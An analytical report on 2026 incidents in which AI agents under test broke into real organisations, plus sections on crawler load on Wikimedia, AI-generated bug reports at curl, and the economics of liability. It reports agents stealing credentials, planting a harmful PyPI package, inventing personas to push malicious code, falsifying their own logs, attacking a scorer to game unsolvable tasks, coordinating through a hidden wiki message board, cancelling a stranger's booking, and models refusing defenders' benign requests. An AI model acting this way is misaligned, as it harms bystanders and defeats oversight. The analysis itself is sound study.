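From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in a user's account on a platform run by a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The user had exposed the account's password. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the platform beyond the use of that account. The agents also took over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud-computing service, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said that its platform remained secure.

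The Decoder reports that, according to an OpenAI update, the agents had compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. Outside researchers added to the list in September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had been using a German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI had known for weeks without disclosing it. Two days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported more affected sites.

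A company with Hugging Face's security staff and AI tools could detect the agents within days. The owner of a small wiki may have neither, much like the museum whose website an agent overloads.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding the first suspicious records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April.

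Four of the runs involved the same victim. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in, collected credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which makes the damage sound considerably worse than in the July description.

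In another run, an unreleased Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped after working out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

The remaining run affected the most systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The package sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

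Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company might well tolerate a fault that rare in its own product, but a single run put harmful code on 15 systems whose owners had no part in the test.

Anthropic told its contractor on 27 July and tried to tell the three companies the same day. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of test runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for Claude to examine. This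 search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search makes another large undiscovered intrusion less likely, but it relied on an Anthropic model to judge what Anthropic models had done. The first search, which also used AI agents, had missed a case that was later discovered because Anthropic had agreed to show its records to an outside party.

### One contractor, four developers

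All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that developers hire to measure their models' hacking ability. Irregular's tests also led to the intrusions that Meta and Google confirmed, and to a second OpenAI case, separate from the one involving Hugging Face.

In that second case, Irregular had told a model that it had no internet access, although it did. OpenAI (2026) explains that the fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. The model broke into the real website and then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and found no effects beyond the site's own data.

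Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this, like Anthropic's incidents, to a configuration error that left the internet accessible. A CNN report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective.

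Google was the last of the four developers to disclose a case. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, writes that the fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and that the model stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). TechSpot, in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. That is a little harsh if Irregular notified the developers in late July, as it says it did, because Google would then have kept quiet for seven or eight weeks.

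Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target that had the same name as a real company. More than one of these attacks may have hit the same company, though none of the developers has said so.

Accounts of the contractor's mistake do not quite match. Irregular told The Wall Street Journal that the internet access was unintentional. But a source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said the test environment was online to make the results realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

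On either account, a developer could have found the open connection by testing for it before the exercise. Developers still needed to do that check after hiring a specialist. Four of them had hired the same one, so one kind of mistake affected all four.

### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

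UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated network attack, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of them during a long attempt to get harmful code into a public software project, inventing people to argue for the code. The project's maintainer rejected it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

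AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that the margin was sometimes narrow and that the outcome had depended on people being careful. The maintainer was in effect the test's last safeguard, without having agreed to any of this.

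### Government websites

OpenAI continued to find cases as it reviewed its records, and on 16 September it disclosed six more, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several in which models hid mistakes or passed messages inside OpenAI. It also describes incidents that reached outside the company, in which one model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys and others uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking.

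Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used two websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and data from the Census Bureau, in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read only public information on these sites. OpenAI found no use of SEC accounts and no change to SEC data, so this was far milder than the intrusion at Hugging Face.

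Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The hack failed, and the department saw no effect on its systems. Transluce also found agents misusing sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of five states, but could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. The people who run state websites probably cannot always tell whose agents are using them either, since even a lab that specialises in studying agents could not.

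### How long the victims waited

The table shows the number of days from the intrusion, or from the latest date it could have happened, to the developer's or tester's notice. Meta is not included because it had not finished its investigation when it confirmed its case.

| Case | Why the agents could get online | Who detected it | Days until the victim heard | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Hugging Face, July | A previously unknown software flaw | Hugging Face | 9 | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories, credentials and some private data taken |
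| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | Contractor's environment left online | Anthropic, in a later review | At least 88 for the earliest | Data copied and records deleted at one company; harmful package run on 15 systems; another company's application entered |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Contractor's environment left online | Anthropic, in August | At least 182 | Outside systems entered; no worse than the other three, on a first assessment |
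| Google, May | Contractor's environment left online | Irregular, which told the developers in late July | About 57 or more | Three companies entered; reportedly nothing taken |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Contractor's environment left online | Irregular | Unknown, as OpenAI gave no date for the intrusion | One website entered and operated |
| UK AISI, July | Access allowed on purpose | UK AISI | At most 10 for GitHub, which hosted the project | No real-world harm found |

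The figure for Google assumes that Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic on 27 July, as Anthropic's account implies.

Once the developers knew about an intrusion, they told the victims fairly quickly. Anthropic took three days, out of at least 88 that had passed since its April incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Nearly all the delay came earlier, while the evidence was unread in the developers' own records. A notification deadline that starts at discovery would therefore have shortened these delays very little.

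### Operational failure, human recklessness or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. Anthropic reasoned that Claude had been wrongly told in its prompt that there was no internet access, so it arguably had good reason to treat the real companies it came across as part of the test. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own. The company expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and further alignment work could overcome the problem.

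By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

Several experiments led to the change. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could draw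 the right conclusion but had avoided it during the task.

The same method undermined the most hopeful part of the July account, in which a research model had stopped its attack by itself. When researchers reran that model, it usually continued the attack, so its good behaviour may have been luck. The results for Opus 4.7 were somewhat better. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

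Anthropic then built a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These rates need careful interpretation because the newer models did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this experiment. The improvement is encouraging, but 30% is still high for behaviour that could damage someone else's computer.

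A false belief is a weaker excuse in OpenAI's case, because METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 found the improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. In roughly 7% of the records that METR assessed, an agent had falsified its own actions, always on a small scale.

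Many of the agents had been given tasks that could not be solved, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers, but they assumed that OpenAI would also check how they got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

Training probably contributed too. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

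Every run in the British tests had internet access, but in 112 of the 122 runs the agents did nothing AISI objected to, so an open connection was not enough to cause an attack. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models stayed within bounds in all 44 of theirs. The comparison between models is rough, since some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online, and weaker models may have lacked the skill to misbehave in this way. Faulty instructions also made some runs look impossible to solve by permitted means, but in other runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to finish properly.

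Critics in government blamed people for the incidents. In a joint letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, saw "significant security errors" by OpenAI and in the outside software it relied on. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Fried and Sabin reported that many security experts agreed that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told the two reporters that models had improved faster than the company expected and that it also had things to fix internally.

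The critics have a strong point about prevention. Even after its change of mind, Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened in an environment properly cut off from the internet. A developer can isolate a test environment without understanding why a model is reckless. The models' faults matter more when agents work for customers, because those agents generally have to be online. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on.

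Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and going ahead anyway, and the evidence for it differs between Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI. Anthropic's staff did not know that the connection was open, so their failure to check was closer to carelessness. AISI knew that its agents were online and had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models, but admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The case for recklessness is strongest for OpenAI, because its staff knew by 5 July that agents had seized control of an internal service, and the company resumed testing two days later. However, the leaders in charge had not grasped that the agents were working together.

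Outsiders have had little chance to examine those decisions. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and read few records from before 7 July. The events in May and OpenAI's own handling of the incident were outside its remit. It had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published findings, though METR said it had noted any removal that hid something important to its conclusions. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about reports that it had restricted independent auditing. METR praised the company for answering questions and supplying more data on request, but acknowledged that it had made some drafting choices partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Almost all public information about why staff let the June test continue therefore comes from OpenAI.

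## How AI crawlers and agents burden websites and volunteer projects

Most automated visitors to websites request public pages, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which stole credentials and ran commands on its servers. The site's owner still has to pay to serve those pages. Many of these visitors are crawlers, programs that follow links and download page after page, often to collect training data for AI models. Others are agents fetching something for a user, like the one that collected museum opening hours for the travel company.

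### What a page request costs

A large website keeps copies of popular pages in a cache, a store on servers close to its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has caches in data centres around the world. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) explains that the data centre closest to a reader sends its own copy of an article if somebody nearby has recently opened it. Otherwise the request goes to a core data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back, and the closest data centre keeps a copy.

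People tend to read the same articles as one another, so the cache can answer most of them. Crawlers also read pages that hardly anyone visits, and more of their requests reach the core. According to the three authors, who work at the Foundation, bots make about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Out of every 100 page views and every 100 units of expensive traffic:

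Bots: 65 units ÷ 35 page views = 1.86 units per view

People: 35 units ÷ 65 page views = 0.54 units per view

A bot's page view therefore causes about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. If bots read the same pages as people, their 35 views would cause about 19 units of expensive traffic instead of 65, and the total would fall by 46%. So nearly half of the expensive traffic seems to come from which pages bots read rather than how many they read. This estimate is rough because some expensive requests are not page views.

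People's requests can also use a lot of server resources when news breaks, because editors keep changing the article and every change makes the cached copies out of date. In slides presented to the IETF, a body that sets technical standards for the internet, Wikimedia staff gave the example of the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025. Such surges are temporary, unlike crawler traffic.

Crawlers also use up a site's spare capacity. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the Foundation's servers could handle. Many visitors also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of the Foundation's internet connections were full and some readers had to wait for pages to load. People caused this surge, but Mueller and colleagues argue that the Foundation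 would normally have had enough spare capacity for it and that bots were already using some of that capacity.

A small museum may have one server and no cache, so that server has to process every request, even for popular pages.

### Wikimedia's figures since 2025

While moving some of their systems, the Foundation's staff noticed that only a fraction of the requests reaching the core data centres came from software that ran the JavaScript code in a page, as web browsers do. They looked more closely and found the 65% figure. They also found that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attribute most of this growth to bots that copy pictures for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million media files.

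Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation was still citing the 50% figure in October 2026, but as growth in overall bandwidth. The original measurement covered only media files and is now more than a year and a half old.

The bot shares may be too low, because some bots are built to look human. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the encyclopedia seemed to have many more human visitors in May and June 2025, a lot of them from Brazil. After improving its detection, the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that much of the increase came from such bots.

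At the end of 2025, about 33% of automated requests to Wikimedia's APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data, came from programs that had not identified themselves, according to MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*. To reduce this share, the Wikimedia Foundation planned low limits on anonymous requests from March 2026 and higher limits for identified users from April. The 33% can't be compared directly with the earlier 65% figure because it counts requests regardless of the resources they use and leaves out bots that log in.

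Staff time is harder to measure. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists a target for the Foundation's reliability engineers to spend 50% less time fighting scrapers, crawlers that copy a site's content. The target suggests that scraping is more than a minor nuisance, but we can't tell from a percentage how much staff time it takes up.

### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Wikidata is the free database of facts behind Wikipedia, and researchers, librarians and programmers search it through a public query service. That service worked badly for almost 95 hours between 7 and 11 May 2026. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026) recounts the Wikimedia Foundation's incident report, in which half of all outside requests timed out at the worst point. Six servers were giving answers from data more than 20 hours old.

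The engineers based their first limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests, which missed one of the scrapers. Somebody found it on the last day by reading the logs by hand. Sampling is good at catching a program that sends millions of light requests, but it can easily miss one that sends a few very demanding ones. A program that sends 100 queries has a 46% chance of not appearing in such a sample. The engineers later removed the limits, which had also blocked some legitimate users.

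In October, the Foundation said that agents it believed were OpenAI's were among the service's heavy users. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, the agents had crawled millions of pages on its sites and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, which might have contributed to the May outage. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Nobody has shown that the agents caused the outage. The incident report attributes it to "aggressive web scrapers" without naming a company, and the Foundation has not said whether the scraper its engineers found by hand was OpenAI's.

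The service was also fragile. It runs on Blazegraph, a database program that its developers abandoned in 2018, and the Foundation plans to move everyone off it within the year. A sturdier service might have survived the same traffic, so Wikimedia is partly responsible for the outage, though the old software had been adequate for people and for programs that made modest use of it.

Scrapers had already taken the service down completely in January. An engineer hurriedly blocked traffic that lacked proper identification. This also shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour and who had no part in the scraping or the decision to block it.

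### Code hosts, archives and small sites

Sites that host software code are especially exposed to crawlers. They can generate a separate page for every past version of every file, and few people open most of those pages, so a cache helps little. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) mentions SourceHut, an open-source development platform, in its account of projects struggling with AI crawlers. Bots also scrape Wikimedia's code review and bug tracking tools.

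In January 2025, the Linux news site LWN reported that AI scrapers were slowing the site down for everyone. According to heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, LWN compared the traffic to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a site with requests to knock it offline. The same month, OpenAI's crawlers took down the online shop of Triplegangers, a company that sells 3D models, according to Processor's *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*. A shop loses sales while its site is down, so the crawling cost Triplegangers more than bandwidth.

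Bot traffic also makes it harder for archives to judge whether anyone needs their material, because they rely on visit counts. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, which runs an open archive of data for aid work, says that worldwide internet traffic grew by 19% in 2025 while traffic from AI bots and crawlers almost quadrupled. The Centre's staff now have to separate bots from people before they can tell whether a dataset with 10,000 visits has helped many aid workers or none.

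Agents can also burden a site without crawling it. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, leaving their database queries and one user's access key in a publicly readable log. Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, to leave each other links. The edits used almost no bandwidth, but the teacher may have to find and remove them one at a time.

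These accounts come from sites where something went wrong, and each site measured the problem in its own way or not at all. They show that crawling can do real damage to sites of very different sizes, but we can't use them to estimate what share of websites is harmed or the total cost.

The companies responsible are often unknown as well. Triplegangers could name OpenAI, but Wikimedia's 2025 figures don't break down the traffic by company, and according to heise online, the Foundation probably could not identify the operators. Even when Wikimedia investigated OpenAI's agents in particular, it complained about how much effort attribution took. Proposals for charging agents usually start with identification because a site cannot bill visitors it cannot identify.

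### What websites get in return

Most website owners used to welcome crawlers because search engines sent readers back. Mueller and colleagues accept that this worked for Wikipedia. An AI system that answers a question directly gives the reader less reason to visit the source. In its plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reports falling page views and fewer visitors from Google, along with "unprecedented increases in bot traffic". The drop in visitors and the rise in bot traffic could have separate causes, but they are poor evidence that crawling still brings in enough visitors to justify the load. The museum may do better than Wikipedia, since anyone who learns its opening hours from a chatbot still has to come to the building.

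A stronger defence is that Wikimedia exists to spread knowledge and allows anyone to copy its content. The Foundation may even be to blame for some of the traffic. In a comment below the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that people can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which puts much less strain on the servers, but that no public bulk download of Commons media had existed for over a decade. The Foundation's rules for bots also limited media downloads to 25 megabits per second. A company that followed this limit would have needed about 533 days to copy all 144 million files on Commons, even if the average file were only one megabyte.

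Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that the Foundation already offers in bulk. AI companies collect data from the whole web and would rather use one tool everywhere than a special method for each site. If she is right, a bulk download of Commons would help researchers and volunteers but would not stop most of the crawling. The Foundation also has paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* says these deals can be read as recovering costs but come uncomfortably close to fencing off a shared resource.

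Sam Altman of OpenAI offered a broader defence to Politico on the day Wikimedia published its findings. He argued that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them, as Greig reports. The benefits could well be larger than the harm, since many people who read Wikipedia also use ChatGPT. But the benefits aren't distributed in proportion to the costs. Wikimedia's donors pay for the servers whether or not they use an AI model, and OpenAI would have little reason to reduce the load its agents put on websites even if doing so cost it almost nothing.

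### Bug reports that nobody checked

Servers can turn away excess requests automatically, but a person has to read each report of a security flaw, because ignoring a real one could leave every user of the software open to attack.

The curl project, which develops an open-source program for transferring data and is led by Daniel Stenberg, used to pay people who found security flaws through a bug bounty. In January 2026, it received seven submissions in sixteen hours and had received 20 so far that year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. Even this small number was a burden, because somebody had to understand each supposed flaw and try to reproduce it before rejecting the report. Many of the reports were "slop", AI-generated text that the sender had not properly checked.

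A bounty makes machine-written reports worth sending even when nearly all of them are wrong. Suppose it pays $1,000 and one report in a hundred earns it. Each report is worth $10 on average to a sender who may have spent a minute on it. If the maintainers need an hour to check each one, they spend 100 hours to find one real flaw. Before AI, a sender had to spend time writing a convincing report, which limited how many reports came in.

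According to LWN, Stenberg tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four honest answers, people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make problems up in bad faith. Curl still accepts valid reports but no longer pays for them, so other people's bad reports have cost careful researchers their rewards.

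Stenberg thinks the underlying problem is people more than AI, since a person chooses to send each report. He has a point, but AI made sending one much easier. The maintainers had no practical way to make the senders or the companies behind the models pay for the time spent reading the reports.

Code contributions create similar work, because a maintainer has to understand a change before accepting it. The maintainer who rejected an agent's harmful code during the British government's tests had to review it first. Wikipedia's editors have to review edits in the same way. OpenAI's agents apparently made most of their edits on practice pages that ordinary readers don't see. But some edits changed the settings of a citation tool, and Wikimedia believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and get the community's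 approval, but nobody had asked for approval for these agents.

### Bug reports that are right

AI also finds real flaws in curl. Stenberg can point to over a hundred AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* on Michael Tsai's blog. A project that refused every report written with AI would have lost those too. Nobody has established what share of the AI-assisted reports were good, so we can't tell from these successes whether reading all the reports was worth the time. Curl's users clearly benefited, since they got the fixes without having to read any reports.

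A valid report can take more of a maintainer's time than a false one because, after confirming the flaw, the maintainer has to repair it, test the repair and publish a new release. If a project gets six valid reports a week and can repair four flaws, it will have 20 unrepaired flaws after ten weeks. Those flaws existed before they were reported, but the delay becomes more dangerous as models improve, because attackers may use models to find them too. In July, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online. Stenberg ended the bounty several months earlier, and the share of valid reports he receives may have risen since.

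AI companies have given some help. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, as Stenberg noted in May 2026. Maintainers can use the model to look for flaws before attackers do, and it can presumably also draft repairs. But a person still has to decide whether each repair is safe to release. For a project short of volunteers, paying someone to do that work may be more useful than providing a model that finds more flaws to fix.

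### One place up the waiting list

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects an AI model to a person's accounts and other tools. It soon found how to book classes weeks beyond the normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes its reply: "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already." The agent had discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and had tested this by cancelling the spot of the person in first place.

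Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back, but it couldn't. Information Age reports that he then had it write to the software's provider about the flaw.

The story calls for some caution because it rests largely on Andrew's account and his exchange with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, called the incident "pretty fun" but said the latest models from leading companies would usually refuse to do such a thing. Some retellings also exaggerate. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the agent bumped someone from the class itself, but fuller accounts mention only the waiting list. Still, the agent needed only an ordinary flaw, a missing permission check. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), responded to the report the next day, advising people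 to review what their agents do and websites to check who is making a request.

Andrew gained much less than the other person lost. If no places in the class came free, the cancellation made no difference to either of them. If any did, the person who had been first lost a place in the class. Andrew benefited only if exactly three came free, because with one or two he still didn't get in, and with four or more he would have got in anyway.

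Andrew had not explicitly approved the cancellation, and he learned of it only because the agent told him. The person removed from the waiting list may never have found out, since being dropped looks much the same as never getting a place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) predicts that billions of agents could soon be acting for people in this way. Many of the losses would be too small to justify a complaint, even if the person affected noticed them and could work out whose agent was responsible.

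## Who pays for the damage, and how that affects the care developers take

Hugging Face was better placed than most victims to recover its losses, because it had a security team, learned within days whose agents had broken in, and could afford lawyers. Yet neither company has announced any payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face. The person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list may have had none of Hugging Face's advantages.

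### Hugging Face's bill

The agents did little deliberate damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. Hugging Face could not assume this at the time, so much of its work went into ruling out something worse.

Rob T. Lee, a co-author of an industry post-mortem, wrote for the SANS Institute that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered test code across its machines, and responders could not distinguish it from rootkits, the hidden programs intruders use to keep control of a computer. The agents' records also mixed real actions with invented ones, so it was safer to replace a machine than to work out what had happened on it.

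Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It has not published any of these costs. The Stack's *Hugging Face hacked* reports that the company's annual recurring revenue reached $100 million in the summer. At that rate, a $1 million bill would equal nearly four days' revenue.

Hugging Face's users also had work to do, because the company advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) puts the number of individual users at 18 million. If only 1% of them spent ten minutes on this, the total would be 30,000 hours, worth $1.2 million at $40 an hour. The 1% and the $40 are guesses, but they show how a small chore for each user can add up to a large cost that no company's accounts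 include.

The loss of private data is harder to price. In July, Lee wrote that no user data had been taken, according to Hugging Face. OpenAI later said an agent had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file contained material for a cybersecurity test, which is probably less sensitive than medical or financial records, but its owner had chosen to keep it private.

### The models that refused to help

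Hugging Face lost time when commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack. It did not name the models, but The Stack quotes Anthropic's explanation from two weeks earlier that it had deliberately set its safety filters to block some requests "that we know are likely benign".

Strict filters make sense for a developer because it would get the blame if an attacker used its model. But when those filters block a defender's request, the defender bears the delay. A safeguard can therefore have an externality of its own, even when it does more good than harm.

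Hugging Face had the computers and the staff to run another model itself. Lee recommends that every security team choose and test such a model before an emergency. This is sensible advice, but it gives thousands of organisations more work. Developers could reduce this work by approving defenders in advance. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the intrusion, and invited other defenders to apply.

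### What OpenAI bore

By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million GPU hours on its investigation. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that run AI models. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had its models read more than 7 billion log entries. The estimated cost of this computing is $4 million to $15 million, or $1.33 to $5 per GPU hour, and Forlini considers $7 million a safe bet. OpenAI may have taken the chips from its research instead of paying for more, in which case the real loss was the delay to that research.

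OpenAI also hired outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. It began fully rebuilding a compromised research cluster and stopped all work on the research model that had led the attack and on models derived from it. Part of what it spent training those models may now be wasted.

These costs were substantial, but most would have arisen even if Hugging Face had not been affected. OpenAI's agents had also taken over part of the company's own research network, which it would have had to investigate and rebuild. A company can spend millions on its own repairs without bearing any of its victim's costs.

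| Cost | Who bore it | What is public | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Hugging Face | Outside specialists; more than 17,000 recorded events | Not published |
| New credentials and rebuilt machines | Hugging Face | About a third of its infrastructure, according to Lee | Not published |
| New tokens and account checks | Hugging Face's users | Advice to users | Nobody has counted it |
| Exposure of private data | Hugging Face and some users | Files and dataset rows that agents copied | Nobody has counted it |
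| Software repairs and updates | JFrog and its customers | Repairs to Artifactory, JFrog's package software | Nobody has counted it |
| Police, legislators and courts | Taxpayers | A police report, official letters and lawsuits | Nobody has counted it |
| Computing for the investigation | OpenAI | 3 million GPU hours by early August | Estimated at $4–15 million |
| Advisers, rebuilding and a shelved model | OpenAI | A description of the work | Not published |
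| Delayed training | OpenAI | A two-week pause, and longer for its largest run | Not published |

The only monetary estimate covers OpenAI's computing, so we cannot say which company lost more. OpenAI's costs are also easier to see because it published a long account of its response. The users' costs may be large in total, but nobody has a reason to add them up.

### How much care is worth buying?

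The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that businesses do too much of an activity when part of its cost falls on others, and that a tax equal to that part could correct this. Later writers on accident law, including Steven Shavell in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), studied how much a business will spend to prevent accidents.

Let x be a developer's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if one happens. The total cost to society is:

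x + p(x)L

More care costs more but makes an accident less likely. The total is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. But a developer that expects to bear only a share s of the loss will minimise a different sum:

x + s·p(x)L

The share of the loss that the developer can expect to pay, s, is the product of three factors: the chance that the victim identifies the developer, the chance that the victim then makes a claim, and the fraction of the loss that a successful claim recovers.

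To use invented numbers, suppose an intrusion would cost outsiders $10 million, and spending $400,000 on monitoring would cut its probability from 10% to 2%.

Expected loss without monitoring: 10% × $10 million = $1,000,000

Expected loss with monitoring: 2% × $10 million = $200,000

The monitoring saves society $800,000 in expected losses, twice what it costs. Suppose the victim has a 60% chance of identifying the developer and a 50% chance of then filing a claim, and that a claim recovers 80% of the loss.

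s = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24

Saving to the developer: 0.24 × $800,000 = $192,000

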